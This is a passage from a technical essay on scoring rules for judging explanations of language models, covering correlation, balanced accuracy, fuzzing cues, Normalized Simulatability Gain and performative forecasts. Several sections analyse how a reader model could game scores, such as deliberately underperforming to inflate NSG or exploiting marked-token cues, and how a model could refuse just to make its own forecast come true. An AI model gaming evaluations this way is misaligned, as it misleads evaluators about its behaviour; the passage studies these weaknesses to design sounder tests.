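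The experiment is limited evidence about readers of explanations, because it tested forecasts of world events rather than of another model's behaviour. The comparison of all five rules used one training run per rule, with the same settings for every rule rather than the best for each. Turtel and colleagues also kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log loss at 6.9 and made it more like the bounded rules. The safest lesson for anyone training a language model as a reader is to avoid a rule that gives little weight to the probabilities the reader will often need to report.

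### Arguments from axioms

Some researchers have tried to settle the choice in general by listing properties a good loss should have and working out which losses have them. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) summarises the older results, such as the derivation of log loss from locality. In 1998, Reinhard Selten derived the Brier score from axioms that include neutrality, which requires the expected extra loss to stay the same if the forecast and the true probabilities are swapped. A different neutrality axiom leads to the spherical score.

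These proofs are sound, but using one to choose a loss still requires deciding which property we want. Neutrality, for instance, requires the same penalty for reporting 0 when the true probability is 0.01 as for reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0. Few people would consider those mistakes equally bad if the output were dangerous.

d'Eon and colleagues make their own proposal for models of how people play games, where researchers can watch many people face the same choice. An evaluator who runs a language model repeatedly on one input is in the same position. One of their axioms requires that if a forecast is at least as close to the observed frequency for every option as a rival forecast, and closer for some option, it must get the better score. KL divergence fails this. Suppose 100 people choose among three options and 1, 19 and 80 of them pick each. A forecast of 0, 0.2 and 0.8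 is nearly right, while a forecast of 0, 1 and 0 is badly wrong, but both have an infinite KL divergence because both called the first option impossible.

Under another axiom, a forecast's loss should rise when the observed frequencies move away from it. For example, a forecast of 60 per cent defection and 40 per cent cooperation is perfect if six out of ten players defect, and its Brier score is 0.48. If nine out of ten defect, the forecast is wrong, yet its Brier score improves to 0.36 because the players are more predictable. d'Eon and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that averages a separate score for each observation fails this axiom. They recommend the squared distance between the forecast and the observed frequencies, which is 0 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

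This changes the number a researcher reports but not the winner, just as subtracting the irreducible part of an expected score does. D'Eon and colleagues see no objection to using ordinary scoring rules for training. Their complaint about KL divergence is less persuasive for safety tests. Calling an output impossible when it occurs once in 100 runs is the kind of mistake a safety test should catch, yet the squared distance for that mistake is only 0.0001.

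### Matching the loss to the purpose

Axioms alone can't determine which loss to use, because the choice also depends on what people will do with the predictions. The table below is organized by the type of output and the purpose of the test. An evaluator with two purposes can ask for a separate report for each and score each report with the matching loss.

| Target output | Purpose of the test | What the reader reports | Loss |
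|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Support a single guess, with all wrong guesses equally bad | Most likely label | Zero-one loss |
| Label | Compare explanations without letting one input dominate | Probability of each label | Brier score |
| Label, including rare ones | Expose false claims of "always" and "never" | Probability of each label, none of them 0 | Log loss |
| Yes/no answer | Support a decision with a known threshold t | Probability of Yes | t for each false alarm, 1 − t for each miss |
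| Rating on an ordered scale | Give credit for near misses | Probability of each rating | Ranked probability score |
| Free text | Predict what the model does, whatever its wording | Probability of each class of answer | Log loss or Brier score |
| Number | Predict totals and averages | Mean | Squared error |
| Number | Keep the typical miss small | Median | Absolute error |
| Number | Guard against underestimates that are k times as bad as overestimates | The k/(k + 1)-quantile | Pinball loss |
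| Number | Find out how unsure the reader is | Full forecast | CRPS |
| Activation that is usually zero | Separate when a feature is active from how strongly | Probability of zero, and a forecast of the size if it isn't zero | Log loss or Brier score for the probability, CRPS for the size |
| Several numbers at once | Test whether the reader knows how they are connected | Joint forecast, or samples from it | Energy score |
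| Probability that the evaluator can read | Compare models that differ in randomness | Mean of the reader's belief about it | KL divergence or squared distance |
| Very small probability | Treat relative errors alike at every level of rarity | Mean of the reader's belief about it, above 0 | Itakura–Saito loss |

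## Which common explanation scores do not reward honest prediction?

Researchers who explain the neurons and features inside language models rarely use the losses in the table above. They usually report a correlation, a balanced accuracy or an AUC, and higher is better for all three. Readers can do well on these scores even if they misstate how strongly or how often a neuron responds. A poor choice of test items can distort the results even more than a poor choice of formula.

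### Simulation and correlation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then acted as the reader, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of the test passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations over all the tokens together. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual activations lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

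OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Researchers still use the measure. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents higher activation correlation as the advantage of its explanation method.

To find the best report, write r for the reader's prediction, y for the activation, and m for the mean activation given what the reader sees. The remainder, y − m, is unpredictable for the reader and so has no correlation with r. The covariance of r and y therefore equals the covariance of r and m, which gives

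correlation(r, y) = correlation(r, m) × (standard deviation of m ÷ standard deviation of y)

The reader controls only the first factor, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever r = a × m + b, for any positive a and any b. Correlation therefore rewards predictions that match the pattern of the means, even if their level and scale are wrong.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the words are place names, and a feature has an activation of 10 on 40 per cent of the place names and 0 on all other words.

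| Report on place names | Report on other words | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the true mean) | 0 (the true mean) | 0.61 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.61 | 6.00 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.61 | 25.80 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 4.00 |

The second row shows the reports a reader would give after reading that the feature responds to every place name. That explanation is false, and it scores worse than "never active" under squared error, but its correlation is as high as the accurate explanation's.

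There is a good defence of ignoring scale. An explanation such as "place names" contains no units, so the reader can't know whether a typical response is a 3 or a 7 on the simulator's scale. Squared error would penalise the reader for this, even though the scale is arbitrary. Correlation is equivalent to letting the evaluator stretch and shift the predictions to fit the activations before applying squared error, because the smallest error that this can achieve is

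variance of y × (1 − correlation²)

In the example, that is 3.84 × (1 − 0.375) = 2.40. By the same formula, an explanation that scores 0.8 accounts for 64 per cent of the variance after rescaling.

Rescaling each feature separately removes differences in units, but it also hides the difference between "responds to every place name" and "responds to 40 per cent of place names", which is not a matter of units. An evaluator could instead divide each feature's activations by their maximum on separate text, fit a single rescaling of the reader's predictions across all features, and then use squared error. Readers would not have to guess the units, and an explanation that overstated how often a feature responds would usually score worse than an accurate one.

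### Detection, fuzzing and balanced accuracy

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat an explanation as a yes/no classifier. They study features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Since each feature is almost always zero, they argue that predicting when it is active captures most of its behaviour.

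In their detection test, a language model reads the explanation and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

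A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group that developed these tests, describes a detection test with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages for each feature. The test is scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages to which the reader says yes and the share of non-activating passages to which the reader says no. If π is the proportion of test passages that are activating and q is the reader's probability that a particular passage is activating, then a yes adds q/π to the expected score and a no adds (1 − q)/(1 − π), apart from a common factor. Yes is therefore the better answer exactly when q is above π.

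Plain accuracy rewards answering yes whenever q is above one half. With 50 active passages out of 70, π is 0.71, so a reader who is 60 per cent sure that a passage is active would get a better expected score under balanced accuracy by answering no. If the instructions only ask whether the feature is active, an honest reader would presumably answer yes.

Balanced accuracy has an advantage over plain accuracy for rare outputs. In the earlier example, a tenth of requests mention drug doses, and the model refuses 40 per cent of those and 1 per cent of all others. Learning this pattern didn't improve a reader's accuracy, but it does improve their balanced accuracy. The reader's best strategy is to predict a refusal for every request that mentions doses, since 40 per cent is above the overall refusal rate of 4.9 per cent, and an answer for every other request. This correctly predicts 82 per cent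 of the refusals and 94 per cent of the answers, for a score of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a reader who always makes the same prediction. However, a reader who wrongly believes that the model refuses every request that mentions doses would make the same predictions and get the same score.

AUC, the chance that a random active item receives a higher report than a random inactive one, also ignores the size of the probabilities. Suppose the reader thinks two independent items are active with probabilities q₁ and q₂, where q₁ is larger. The chance that only the first is active is q₁(1 − q₂), and the chance that only the second is active is q₂(1 − q₁). The difference is q₁ − q₂, which is positive, so the reader should rank the first item higher. AUC depends only on the ranking, so any increasing transformation of the reader's probabilities is equally good. For example, reports of 0.9 and 0.1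 have the same AUC as reports of 0.0002 and 0.0001.

### When the outcome decides what counts

A proper rule would distinguish between all these reports, but only if the evaluator chooses the test items fairly. Suppose an evaluator scores the place-name feature only on words where it is active. A reader who reports the true means predicts 4 on each of these words and has a squared error of 36. A reader who predicts 10 on every word in the language has an error of 0. Over all words, the first reader does better, with an error of 2.40 compared with 96 for the second.

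Asking for probabilities doesn't make a score reward honest prediction if the score counts only active words. On those words, a reader who honestly reports a 40 per cent chance of activity has a log loss of 0.92, and one who always reports 100 per cent has a log loss of 0.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable and an unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lerch and colleagues scored all three on every outcome, then only on outcomes above 1.64 (roughly the highest 5 per cent). Lower scores are better.

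| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, highest | CRPS, all | CRPS, highest | Log loss, all | Log loss, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranks last on the full set and first on the high outcomes under all three losses. Gneiting's result about losses weighted by the outcome also holds for full probability forecasts. The best report is the reader's belief, reweighted in the same way. Dropping the inactive words gives them a weight of zero, so the best report is that every word is active.

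The effect was weaker when the outcomes were easier to predict, and when there was little enough randomness, the perfect forecaster scored best on the high outcomes too. Features that respond erratically are therefore more susceptible to this effect than features that follow a clear rule.

Lerch and colleagues recommend changing the scoring rule instead of discarding outcomes. When they applied CRPS to every outcome but counted only thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

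Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, warns that even sorting results by outcome is misleading. A shop's honest forecast for any product is above zero, so every product that sold nothing that day looks over-forecast. Similarly, an honest reader will seem to overestimate a feature on words where it did not activate, and will usually seem to underestimate it where it activated most strongly. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast and comparing each group's average outcome with the forecast.

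### Mixing active and inactive items

Most tests include some inactive items, but far too few to match ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues, for example, used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Including too few inactive items changes the best probability to report, even under log loss. Suppose half the words in a test activate the place-name feature and the evaluator draws the rest at random from words that don't. All the active words are place names, but only 6 in 96 of the inactive ones are, so 94 per cent of the place names in the test are active, compared with 40 per cent in ordinary text.

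| Reported chance that a place name is active | Log loss on ordinary text | Log loss in the half-active test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.474 |
| 0.94 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| 0.99 | 0.277 | 0.149 |

(All three readers correctly report 0 for other words.)

The third reader might have read that the feature responds to almost every place name. That explanation is much worse than the accurate one on ordinary text, but the test gives it a higher score.

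The evaluator can fix this by telling readers how the test was built, so that they can adjust. Alternatively, the evaluator can weight each item by how common its type is in ordinary text relative to the test, which here gives weights of 0.08 for active words and 1.92 for inactive ones. The weighted losses then equal those in the middle column on average, but they are noisier, because a test of 200 words would contain only about six inactive place names, and these would account for much of the score.

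Bills and colleagues selected passages for simulation scoring by top-and-random sampling, which combines the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with randomly chosen ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this method is biased, but say researchers use it because it makes scores less noisy while using few resources.

In an example from EleutherAI's post, a feature is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation leaves out this condition. Suppose that "stop" is one word in 1,000 and the feature is active on a fifth of its occurrences, always at the same strength. On ordinary text, predictions from the broad explanation then have a correlation of 0.45 with the feature's activity, and predictions from the exact explanation have a correlation of 1.

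A test of both explanations could use five top passages and five random ones, each 64 words long. Assuming each top passage contains "stop" once, after "don't" or "won't", both explanations score 1 about 77 per cent of the time, because the random passages contain no "stop" on which the feature is inactive. If the random passages contain one such "stop", the broad explanation still scores about 0.91.

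This probably explains why Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found high error rates even for the explanations to which Bills and colleagues' method assigned the highest confidence. The paper tested the claim that a neuron is active on all text about a given concept and on no other text.

### Sanity checks on eighteen scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, attribute those errors to top-and-random sampling. They tested whether 18 scores fall when an explanation becomes much worse. They started with labels showing which inputs contain the concept that best describes a neuron. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones,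 which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on idealised ones that matched a concept perfectly.

The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell, averaged over language and vision models.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
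| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4 | 99.9 | Pass |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fail |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Pass |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fail |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fail |

Recall is the share of active inputs that the explanation covers. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of covered inputs that are active. Three other scores passed: cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

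Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000 and the labels match its activity perfectly. Doubling the number of positive labels makes half of them wrong, but the new mistakes affect only about 0.1 per cent of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995. F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions and checked whether each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its result fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. This is strong evidence for using correlation on representative text if the aim is to choose the right concept from a list.

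These tests don't check whether a score rewards honest probabilities, and F1 passes them without doing so. F1 is twice the number of correct yes answers, divided by the number of yes answers plus the number of active items. Saying yes to one more item that has probability q of being active adds 2q to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. In a large test, this raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. The best answer on one item therefore depends on how well the reader does on the others. A reader whose F1 is 0.4 should say yes to any item with a probability above 0.2, while a reader whose F1 is 0.9 should say yes only above 0.45.

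A proper rule might also fail this test. For readers who report only 0 or 1, squared error equals the error rate, so extra labels on a rare neuron would barely change it either. Squared error does reward honest prediction, but differences between explanations of rare features are small in absolute terms, so evaluators need to compare them with a suitable baseline.

### How much the pipeline moves the scores

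Even with a good formula, scores may depend heavily on details that researchers seldom report. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied four parts of the scoring process for features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B: the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the explanations' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare autoencoder types. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

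They also measured reliability, the share of the variation that reflects stable differences between features. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Score | New random draw | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

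When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this change in the rankings. Some differences between text collections may be real, because a feature can behave differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles, but that can't explain differences between draws from the same collection.

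The study used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the percentages may not carry over to other set-ups. But changing the loss wouldn't remove this kind of noise. Evaluators need more test passages and should repeat the scoring with several draws before they rank individual features.

### Scoring well without the explanation

Test items can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results from 1,001 scoring runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The results were stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of them the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cut the text around it. Chen tried answering yes whenever the middle token was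 marked, without using the explanation or the text. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. Only the positions of the marks on inactive passages are in doubt. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, and it scored 0.969. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

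The language models may not have used these cues. For each of three models, Chen found 16 passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and the models were usually right on them. But their accuracy was somewhat higher for features where counting marks works well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

Top-and-random sampling creates a similar cue. Bills and colleagues' published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts the same activity for every token in those five passages, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. Still, a correlation of 0.2 on such a test is possible without knowing which words matter. Chen therefore suggests also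 reporting the correlation within passages, which gives no credit for identifying the active passages.

A commercial model's simulation scores for 49 features averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on ordinary ones. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not find that the cues had put features in the wrong order. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in how many were active, so the cues may not fully explain the gap in scores.

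### What a proper rule would fix

Detection and fuzzing would be easy to convert to a proper rule. Paulo and colleagues point out that an evaluator can read the scoring model's probability of answering yes, and could apply log loss or the Brier score to it. If the test items were representative of ordinary text, or the evaluator corrected for the mix, an explanation that said "always" instead of "sometimes" would then score worse than an accurate one. Correlation, AUC and balanced accuracy can all fail to penalize that mistake.

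Log loss would not stop a reader from exploiting the marks on Neuronpedia's passages. Suppose active and inactive passages count equally and errors are equally common on both. A reader could ignore the explanation and answer by the middle-token rule, knowing that it is right 97.9 per cent of the time, and report that probability for each answer. The probabilities would be honest and accurate, and the reader's log loss would be 0.10. A reader who was right 83.8 per cent of the time and always reported that probability would have a log loss of 0.44.

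Building the passages differently can remove this problem. When Chen cut ordinary text at random points, the correlation from always predicting activity on the middle token fell from about 0.73 to 0.003. For fuzzing, Chen proposes marking each inactive passage in the same positions as a randomly chosen active passage of the same length. A reader who looked only at the marks would then do no better than chance, but Chen has not yet built or tested such passages.

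## How much of the score belongs to the explanation?

The loss grades the reader's forecast, which depends on the explanation, on what the reader already knew and on how well the reader combined the two. Someone who predicts a spam filter well may have a good explanation, or may simply know how spam filters tend to behave. To find the explanation's share, the evaluator has to score the same reader on the same inputs with and without it:

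gain = average loss without the explanation − average loss with it

ALMANACS included a no-explanation control to show how much of the score belongs to the explanation. The control should include everything else the reader sees, because Chen's rules for neurons scored well from the test items alone.

Language models suit this comparison because the evaluator can start a fresh copy for each forecast. People may improve with practice, so the evaluator can instead divide them at random into two groups, but this takes more people because differences between them add noise.

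### Can a true explanation make forecasts worse?

If the loss is proper, a reader who updates correctly should never expect reading an explanation to increase their loss. Suppose the reader will receive one of several explanations, with probability w(e) of receiving explanation e, and will then hold belief Q(e) about the output. Their belief before reading, Q, must be the average of these later beliefs, weighted by w(e). Otherwise they could predict how their belief would change, and should have changed it already.

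Without an explanation, the reader's expected loss is the generalised entropy H(Q). With one, it is the average of H(Q(e)), which is no higher because H is concave:

the sum of w(e) × H(Q(e)) ≤ H(Q)

The expected gain is therefore never negative. Under a strictly proper rule it is positive unless every explanation would leave the reader with the same belief.

For example, suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.5 to a filter flagging a message. The reader is equally likely to get an explanation that raises this probability to 0.8 or one that lowers it to 0.2. Reading the explanation lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16 and the expected log loss from 0.693 to 0.500.

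The result holds on average, so a true explanation can still worsen the score on particular inputs. If a filter flags 80 per cent of messages about new accounts, but the test happens to contain mostly unflagged ones, a reader who knows the 80 per cent figure will score worse than one who doesn't.

Real readers also don't always update correctly. Suppose the reader overreacts and reports 0.99 instead of 0.8, or 0.01 instead of 0.2. Their expected squared error is 0.196, which is still better than the 0.25 they would have had without reading the explanation. But their expected log loss is 0.929, which is worse than the 0.693 they would have had without it. The explanation is true and informative, but its gain under log loss is negative because the reader overreacted to it.

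Readers may also trust explanations that are false. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, gemma-3-12B-it's explanations of its choices in moral dilemmas increased readers' errors by 30.4 per cent. A reader who knew how unreliable those explanations were could have avoided the extra errors by ignoring them.

### Calibration and resolution

An overconfident reader can produce the same score as an uninformative explanation. With enough test inputs, the evaluator can tell the two apart by splitting the Brier score, here the squared error of the probability of Yes, into components.

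Sort the test inputs into groups that received the same report r, and write o for the share of a group in which the output was Yes. Within the group, the average squared error is (r − o)² + o(1 − o). Now let b be the share of Yes outputs in the whole test. The average of o over all inputs is b, so the average of o(1 − o) is b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². Putting these together gives

Brier score = average of (r − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

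The average of (r − o)² is the calibration error. It is zero if the model outputs Yes 65 per cent of the time when the reader reports 0.65, and likewise for every other report. The average of (o − b)² is the resolution, which measures how well the reader separates inputs that are likely to get a Yes from inputs that aren't. The last term depends only on the model and the test inputs.

Suppose a filter flags 100 of 200 test messages. Two similar readers, Ann and Ben, have different explanations, and each sorts the messages into two groups of 100.

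| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Report for the likelier group | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Messages flagged in that group | 75 | 65 |
| Report for the other group | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Messages flagged in that group | 25 | 35 |
| Calibration error | 0.0400 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

Their scores are equal, but Ann's explanation let her sort the messages much better. If the evaluator learned from separate inputs that her reports of 0.95 and 0.05 should be 0.75 and 0.25, and corrected them, her score would fall to 0.1875. Ben's reports need no correction, so his score would not change.

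An informative explanation can still produce low resolution if the reader fails to understand it. The evaluator can check for this by giving the explanation to a stronger reader, or by giving the same reader an explanation known to be accurate. Readers can usually sort inputs to some extent without an explanation, so the useful figure is the change in resolution when they get one.

Small groups inflate both terms. In a group of ten inputs with a true rate of 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated reader has an expected calibration error of 0.025. If every input gets a different report, each o is 0 or 1, and the calibration error equals the entire Brier score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a correction that also works here. For a group of at least two inputs, subtracting o(1 − o)/(n − 1)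 from (r − o)², where n is the number of inputs, makes the estimate right on average.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues applied the with-and-without comparison to the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

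A negative NSG means that the explanation does harm.

The researchers built 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair came from existing records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The model answered one question and explained its answer. Five language models acted as readers and predicted its answer to the other question. The readers saw the model's original answer in both conditions, so only the explanation changed.

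Every model's explanations helped readers on average. NSG ranged from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, readers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, an NSG of 34.7 per cent. NSG varied as much by subject as by model, averaging 42.8 per cent on diabetes and 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas.

The gain also depended on the reader. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent and gemini-3-flash from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, or NSGs of about 34 and 23 per cent (the two made predictions on different numbers of pairs). A stronger reader can work out more without help, so the explanation has less to add. The five readers still ranked the 18 models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. NSG is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models under the same readers than as a fixed property of an explanation.

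Without explanations, readers often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. Some of the gain may have come from correcting this bias. Qwen3-32B made this mistake 38.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 20.4 per cent with them. Telling readers how often the model changes its answer might have produced some of the same improvement. If readers had reported probabilities, the evaluator could have checked how much of the improvement was in calibration and how much in resolution.

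As a harder control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three largest models from each family and excluded readers from the families involved.

| Family of the explained model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
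| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the model's own explanation led to better predictions than another model's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude gave a combination of reasons, including low pay and education. When the employee had more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five readers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

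Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know things about themselves that an outsider can't work out from their answers. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that a model might observe its own reasoning, or might just have learned facts about itself during training. Either way, the advantage is small. Outsiders' explanations achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so any capable model that gave the same answer could have produced most of the NSG.

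The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. For the six Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which readers saw neither the explanation nor the model's original answer. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest NSG under the standard baseline but the highest under this one. It chose the same option for almost every question, so readers could predict much of its behaviour from its original answer alone.

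### What counting correct answers leaves out

Like any measure based on accuracy, NSG does not reward an explanation that changes the reader's probabilities without changing their answer. It also does not reward a model for stating that it might have answered differently. Suppose the model would answer Yes to the new question 60 per cent of the time. A reader who gives Yes a probability of 0.95 and one who gives it 0.6 both predict Yes, so they are equally accurate, but their expected log losses are 1.23 and 0.67. An explanation that described the decision as close could move a reader from 0.95 to 0.6. According to Mayne and colleagues, a perfectly faithful model would report such uncertainty, but they never observed a model doing so.

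The models were asked to label their confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised readers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model said high, 10.2 when it said medium and 4.5 when it said low. This pattern held for the commercial models but was inconsistent among the smaller open ones. The labels did not predict whether the original answer was correct. A reader who reported probabilities could use the labels by moving further from their prior forecast when the model was confident.

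### Dividing by a baseline

Dividing a gain by a baseline makes results from easy and hard tests look comparable, but it can make a proper scoring rule improper. The rule stays proper if the divisor is a positive number the evaluator fixed in advance, such as the baseline's average loss on separate inputs.

The trouble starts when the divisor depends on the output that the reader is trying to predict. Suppose the baseline forecast is a 0.9 probability of Yes, so its squared error is 0.01 if the output is Yes and 0.81 if it is No. The evaluator divides the reader's squared error by the baseline's. A reader who believes 0.7 then wants to minimise

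0.7 × (1 − r)² ÷ 0.01 + 0.3 × r² ÷ 0.81

and does best by reporting 0.995. The baseline is nearly right when the output is Yes, so the division magnifies the reader's errors in that case.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by adding up the losses before dividing. If the baseline's total loss on the other test inputs is 9, the best report on this input falls from 0.995 to about 0.72. With more inputs, it gets closer to 0.7.

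Another weakness of NSG is that the same reader supplies both accuracies, so a reader who is rewarded for a high NSG can raise it by deliberately doing worse without the explanation. A reader who gets 70 per cent right without the explanation and 80 per cent with it has an NSG of 33 per cent. If they deliberately got only 60 per cent right without it, their NSG would rise to 50 per cent. Subtracting one accuracy from the other without dividing has the same flaw. The evaluator should therefore reward each forecast separately, under a proper loss, and calculate the gain afterwards.

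### When the model can make the forecast come true

So far, we have assumed that the forecast does not influence the output. That may not hold if the model being explained writes the explanation or makes the forecast itself. For example, a model asked whether it will refuse a request could say that it certainly will, and then refuse so that its forecast comes true. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome.

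Write f(r) for the probability of Yes that results when the model reports r. Its expected loss is

S(r, f(r)) = H(f(r)) + d(r, f(r))

Normally a forecaster cannot change the entropy H and can lower the expected loss only by reporting more accurately, which reduces the divergence d. Here the model can also lower H by making its own output easier to predict. If it controls the output completely, it can match any report it makes, and it gets the lowest loss by predicting Yes or No with certainty and then giving that answer.

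When the model has partial control over its output, a proper score can also reward it for an inaccurate report. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts. Suppose the probability of Yes is 0.49 + 0.3r, where r is the probability the model reports. Then 0.7 is the only report that matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the model reports 0.85 instead, the probability becomes 0.745 and the expected squared error falls to 0.201. The report is now wrong by 0.105, but the output has become predictable enough to outweigh that error.

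Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that every strictly proper rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report almost never matches the resulting probabilities unless it rules out some outcome. For yes/no forecasts under the Brier score, they show that the error is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example this limit is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the error that occurs. With two outcomes, an evaluator can design a proper rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but the rule must give accuracy far more weight at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error arbitrarily small.

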